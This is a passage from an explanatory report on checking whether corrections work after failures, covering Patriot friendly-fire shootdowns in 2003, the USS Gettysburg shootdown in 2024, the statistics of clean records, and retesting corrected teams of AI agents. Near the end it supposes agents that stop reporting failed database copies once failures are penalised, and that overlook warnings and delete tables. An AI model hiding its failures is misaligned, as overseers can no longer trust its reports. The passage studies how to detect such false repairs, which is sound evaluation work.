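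Armed forces mostly follow up by recording whether units have carried out an investigation's recommendations. Sometimes they ask outsiders to check. After an American missile destroyed a British jet in 2003, the British board of inquiry recommended that liaison officers at US Central Command track the American response. But a completed recommendation shows only that somebody acted. To learn whether the action worked, a force has to expose the corrected unit to the same danger, usually in an exercise or a test, and count the failures. The US Army tested the missile system involved in this way, with discouraging results.

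### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, classify and fire at a target with little human involvement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two were friendly aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The Tornado's identification transponder was not answering, probably because of a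 power fault that its crew could not see. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Central Command found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), so punishing them would have corrected very little.

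Commanders tried a correction in which units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains this in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Eleven days after the first shootdown, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on Patriot's screens. Two batteries reported a missile, and their agreement made everyone more confident, according to *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026). An officer at battalion headquarters then told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot,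 Lieutenant Nathan White. In Newdick's account, however, the command centre ordered the launch.

If Hawley is right, the standby rule prevented one kind of accidental launch but made another possible. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again in that war, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Their clean record after 2 April is therefore almost no evidence of whether they had become better at telling aircraft from missiles.

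### Dividing the fault, then testing the repair

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. The board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. First, the encrypted identification signal had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it properly. Second, air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board wanted operators to have more control.

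Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the causes further back. Earlier tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this warning. The table combines his findings with those of the two boards.

| Part of the system | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Automation | Classification rules were too broad, and interference could create a false missile |
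| Crews | Training consisted largely of drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held key posts |
| Doctrine | Crews learned to fire early and trust the computer |
| Identification and communications | Transponders failed, and batteries had a poor picture of friendly aircraft |

Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had done what the Army taught them. His argument is persuasive because a replacement crew with the same training would probably have fired too.

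The Army then tested new software meant to fix many of these problems, along with a larger command post meant to give crews a fuller picture. Friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The results showed that the software and its crews together were not yet safe, though training for the test had gone so badly that no one could tell whether the software was at fault. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

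The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg was helping defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. It mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had a hand on the ejection handle. The cruiser also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* points out that Central Command's first announcement mentioned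 only the jet that was shot down.

A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which meant that sailors did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. The investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer supervising the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

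The equipment was also failing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes frequent faults in the system that identifies friendly aircraft, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but they also examined the role of his superiors. His ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. They thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up across the group.

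A new captain took over about a month after the shootdown. The Navy said it had taken action against others but would not name them or describe the action. According to TWZ, the Navy spent more than $55 million on correcting the type of combat system the ship used and started 15 training initiatives. It also found that the identification fault affected other kinds of ship, which is a good reason to look beyond the unit that failed. These steps show effort, but a better measure of the correction would be how often crews fire at a friendly jet with a dead transponder as it approaches among simulated missiles. The Navy could count this in exercises before and after the training.

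Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that a senior official admitted he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything. He had reason to be cautious. Investigators directly compared the Truman's collision with a merchant ship in February 2025 to two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 sailors. After the 2017 collisions, the Navy had promised to deal with poor training and exhaustion, but it still had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea.

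### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a corrected unit still fails on 2 per cent of its missions. The chance that it completes ten in a row without failing is 0.98 to the power of ten, or 82 per cent. A commander who declares the problem solved after ten good missions would therefore usually miss a failure rate this low.

If the failure rate is p and missions are independent, the chance of n clean missions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, we need this chance to be 5 per cent or less, which takes roughly 3/p clean missions.

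| True failure rate | Chance of ten clean missions | Clean missions needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply only if there are no failures. A tester who plans to accept one failure needs 236 missions to show that the rate is below 2 per cent.

For very rare failures, even a whole war may be too short to show whether a correction worked. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights. Even with no correction, another 41,000 such flights would have had about a 14 per cent chance of passing without a friendly shootdown. Near misses can help because they are more common. The Gettysburg misidentified at least two jets but shot down only one, so counting only losses would have missed at least half of the misidentifications.

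The missions also have to resemble the one that failed, because a hundred quiet patrols are little evidence of how a crew will behave in a missile attack.

### Retesting a corrected AI team

Unlike an army, a company using AI agents can repeat an operation under nearly the same conditions, provided it saved enough of the original run. *Chronicle* (2026) recommends replaying the run from a recorded point and changing only one component. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) makes a similar comparison for coding agents, using two copies of a project as it stood just before a past failure was fixed and adding the fix to only one.

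Suppose the database company has told its planner to forward every warning unchanged. The company should first use a copy of the data to replay the lost-records episode many times with the old and new instructions. Next it should vary the episode, for example by making the transfer fail at a different point or wording the log differently, because 149 reruns of one episode can establish the failure rate only for that episode. Finally, it should test the corrected planner with its old teammates and with new ones, because a replacement worker might delete the tables despite the forwarded warning.

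As with any replay, the unchanged team has to be rerun too, for comparison. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined 536 failed runs by teams of agents. Asking the agents to reflect on the failure, or having another agent criticise them, gave no consistent advantage over starting again. A successful rerun therefore did not show that the correction had fixed the original fault.

This mistake is easy to make with small tests. If a run succeeds 40 per cent of the time without any repair, a useless repair has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in at least two of three replays. A developer who tries five useless repairs has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them do so.

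### Whether targeted fixes help

Correcting the suspected agent or step sometimes rescues a failed run. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model guess where a team of agents had gone wrong, edit the plan or message there and let the team continue. This turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks, and 49 per cent on a set of maths problems with a different team framework. On the first two sets, the method confirmed or refuted only 30 to 60 per cent of the guesses. Several edits could also rescue the same run, so a rescue does not prove that the edited step was the only one at fault.

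These edits changed recorded runs, not the agents, so they are weak evidence that a correction will last. The rare-disease teams are a better test because they applied their lessons to new patients, but they gained at most about five percentage points over the best team without lessons.

A repair can also help one model but not another. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, took failed runs by single agents and measured the effect of each possible repair as the chance of success with the new action minus the chance with the original one. In a simulated household, they chose repairs for a small model based on how a larger model performed after each one. These repairs raised the small model's success rate by 25 percentage points less than repairs chosen from its own runs did. The gap was smaller in two other settings, with 7 points of reward in an online shop and 3 points of success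 in customer service.

They also retrained the small model on repairs that had worked. When the retrained version chose repairs for its predecessor, the loss rose to between 55 and 60 points. When the predecessor chose for the retrained version, the loss was only 2 to 5 points, partly because the retrained version had less to gain from any repair. The models were small and worked alone, but the same problem probably affects teams, where teammates carry out much of what follows a correction. A company should therefore repeat its tests with the exact versions it will use, and again whenever a vendor updates one.

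Fixes can break things that worked. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models handled long series of requests to change software. Depending on the model, 37 to 55 per cent of first failures were regressions, in which the agent did what was asked but broke something else. In 1,111 of 1,251 such cases across the tests, the agent broke something it had built for an earlier request. A model classified the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain.

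*Insights Generator* (2026) describes how one sentence in a correction can make an agent perform worse. After a first round of fixes, an agent that filled in tables scored 0.80 on its test. The second round added an instruction to give its best estimate when unsure instead of leaving a cell blank, and the score fell to 0.58. In 12 of the 13 newly failed tasks, the agent had filled cells that were supposed to be blank.

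*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a sensible rule for accepting a fix. The fix must reduce the targeted failure on tasks not used to design it, without breaking too many tasks the agent could already do. The method also records why it rejected a fix, so that nobody proposes the same one again. Developers who test many fixes on the same tasks still need new tasks for the final check, or they may select a fix that passed by luck.

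### Signs of a false repair

Fewer reports of failure are a bad sign if the number of failures has not fallen, because the correction may have given agents a reason to stop reporting. Suppose the database workers leave records behind in 50 of every 1,000 runs and report 40 of those failures. The company starts penalising failed copies, and the reports fall to 15. If a program that counts the records in both databases still finds 50 failures, the penalty has reduced reporting without reducing failures. A rise in reports after a correction can be good news if the independent count does not rise too, because agents may be reporting more of their failures.

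A fault can also move to another agent. The Patriot standby rule stopped the computer from firing on its own, but an ambiguous order then led to the same damage. If the database planner starts forwarding hundreds of trivial warnings, the second worker may learn to ignore them all. The planner's own error rate would still look excellent, so the company has to measure how often the whole team loses records.

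The last sign is that the correction works only on the original case. Patriot crews still had trouble when tests departed from the script, even after the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. A planner might likewise learn to forward any message containing the word "warning" but still drop one that says "40,000 rows skipped". The company can test for this by planting new incomplete copies, described in words that did not appear in the original log.
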